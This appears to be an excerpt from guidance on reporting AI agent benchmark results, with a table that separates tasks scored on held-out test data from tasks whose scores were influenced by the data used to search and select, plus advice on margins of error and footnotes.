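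| Task | Guided the search | Chose the winner | Produced the score | Score | Held-out? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaf disease | Validation (1,000) | Validation (1,000) | Test (1,000) | 91.0% ± 1.8 | Yes |
| Software repair | Validation (150) | Validation (150) | Test (300) | 50.0% ± 5.7 | Yes |
| Science questions | Training (98) | Training (98) | Test (100) | 64.0% ± 9.4 | Yes |
| Web questions | Validation (90) | Validation (90) | Same validation (90) | 30.0% | No |
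| Speech recognition | Test (500) | Test (500) | Same test (500) | 80.0% | No |
| **Average, held-out tasks** | | | | **68.3% ± 3.7** | |
| **Average, other tasks** | | | | **55.0%** | |

The science questions count as held-out because the 100 test questions didn't influence the search, even though the agent had no validation split. The speech task doesn't count as held-out, although its score comes from a split called "test". If nobody can verify how an agent used the data, as with some of the disputed MLE-bench entries, the last column should read "unknown" and the score should go into the second average.

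The margins of error cover only the uncertainty from the choice of test examples. Estimating the differences between runs is a separate step that requires several complete runs of the agent. The last two tasks have no margins, because an ordinary margin would leave out the selection bias and make the scores look more reliable than they are.

The two averages cover different tasks, so the difference between them doesn't measure selection bias. Readers should compare agents on each average separately and give more weight to the held-out one if the two rankings disagree. A note below the table should give the number of candidates and validation requests per run, how often anyone scored the test data, and any tasks the evaluator left out and why.
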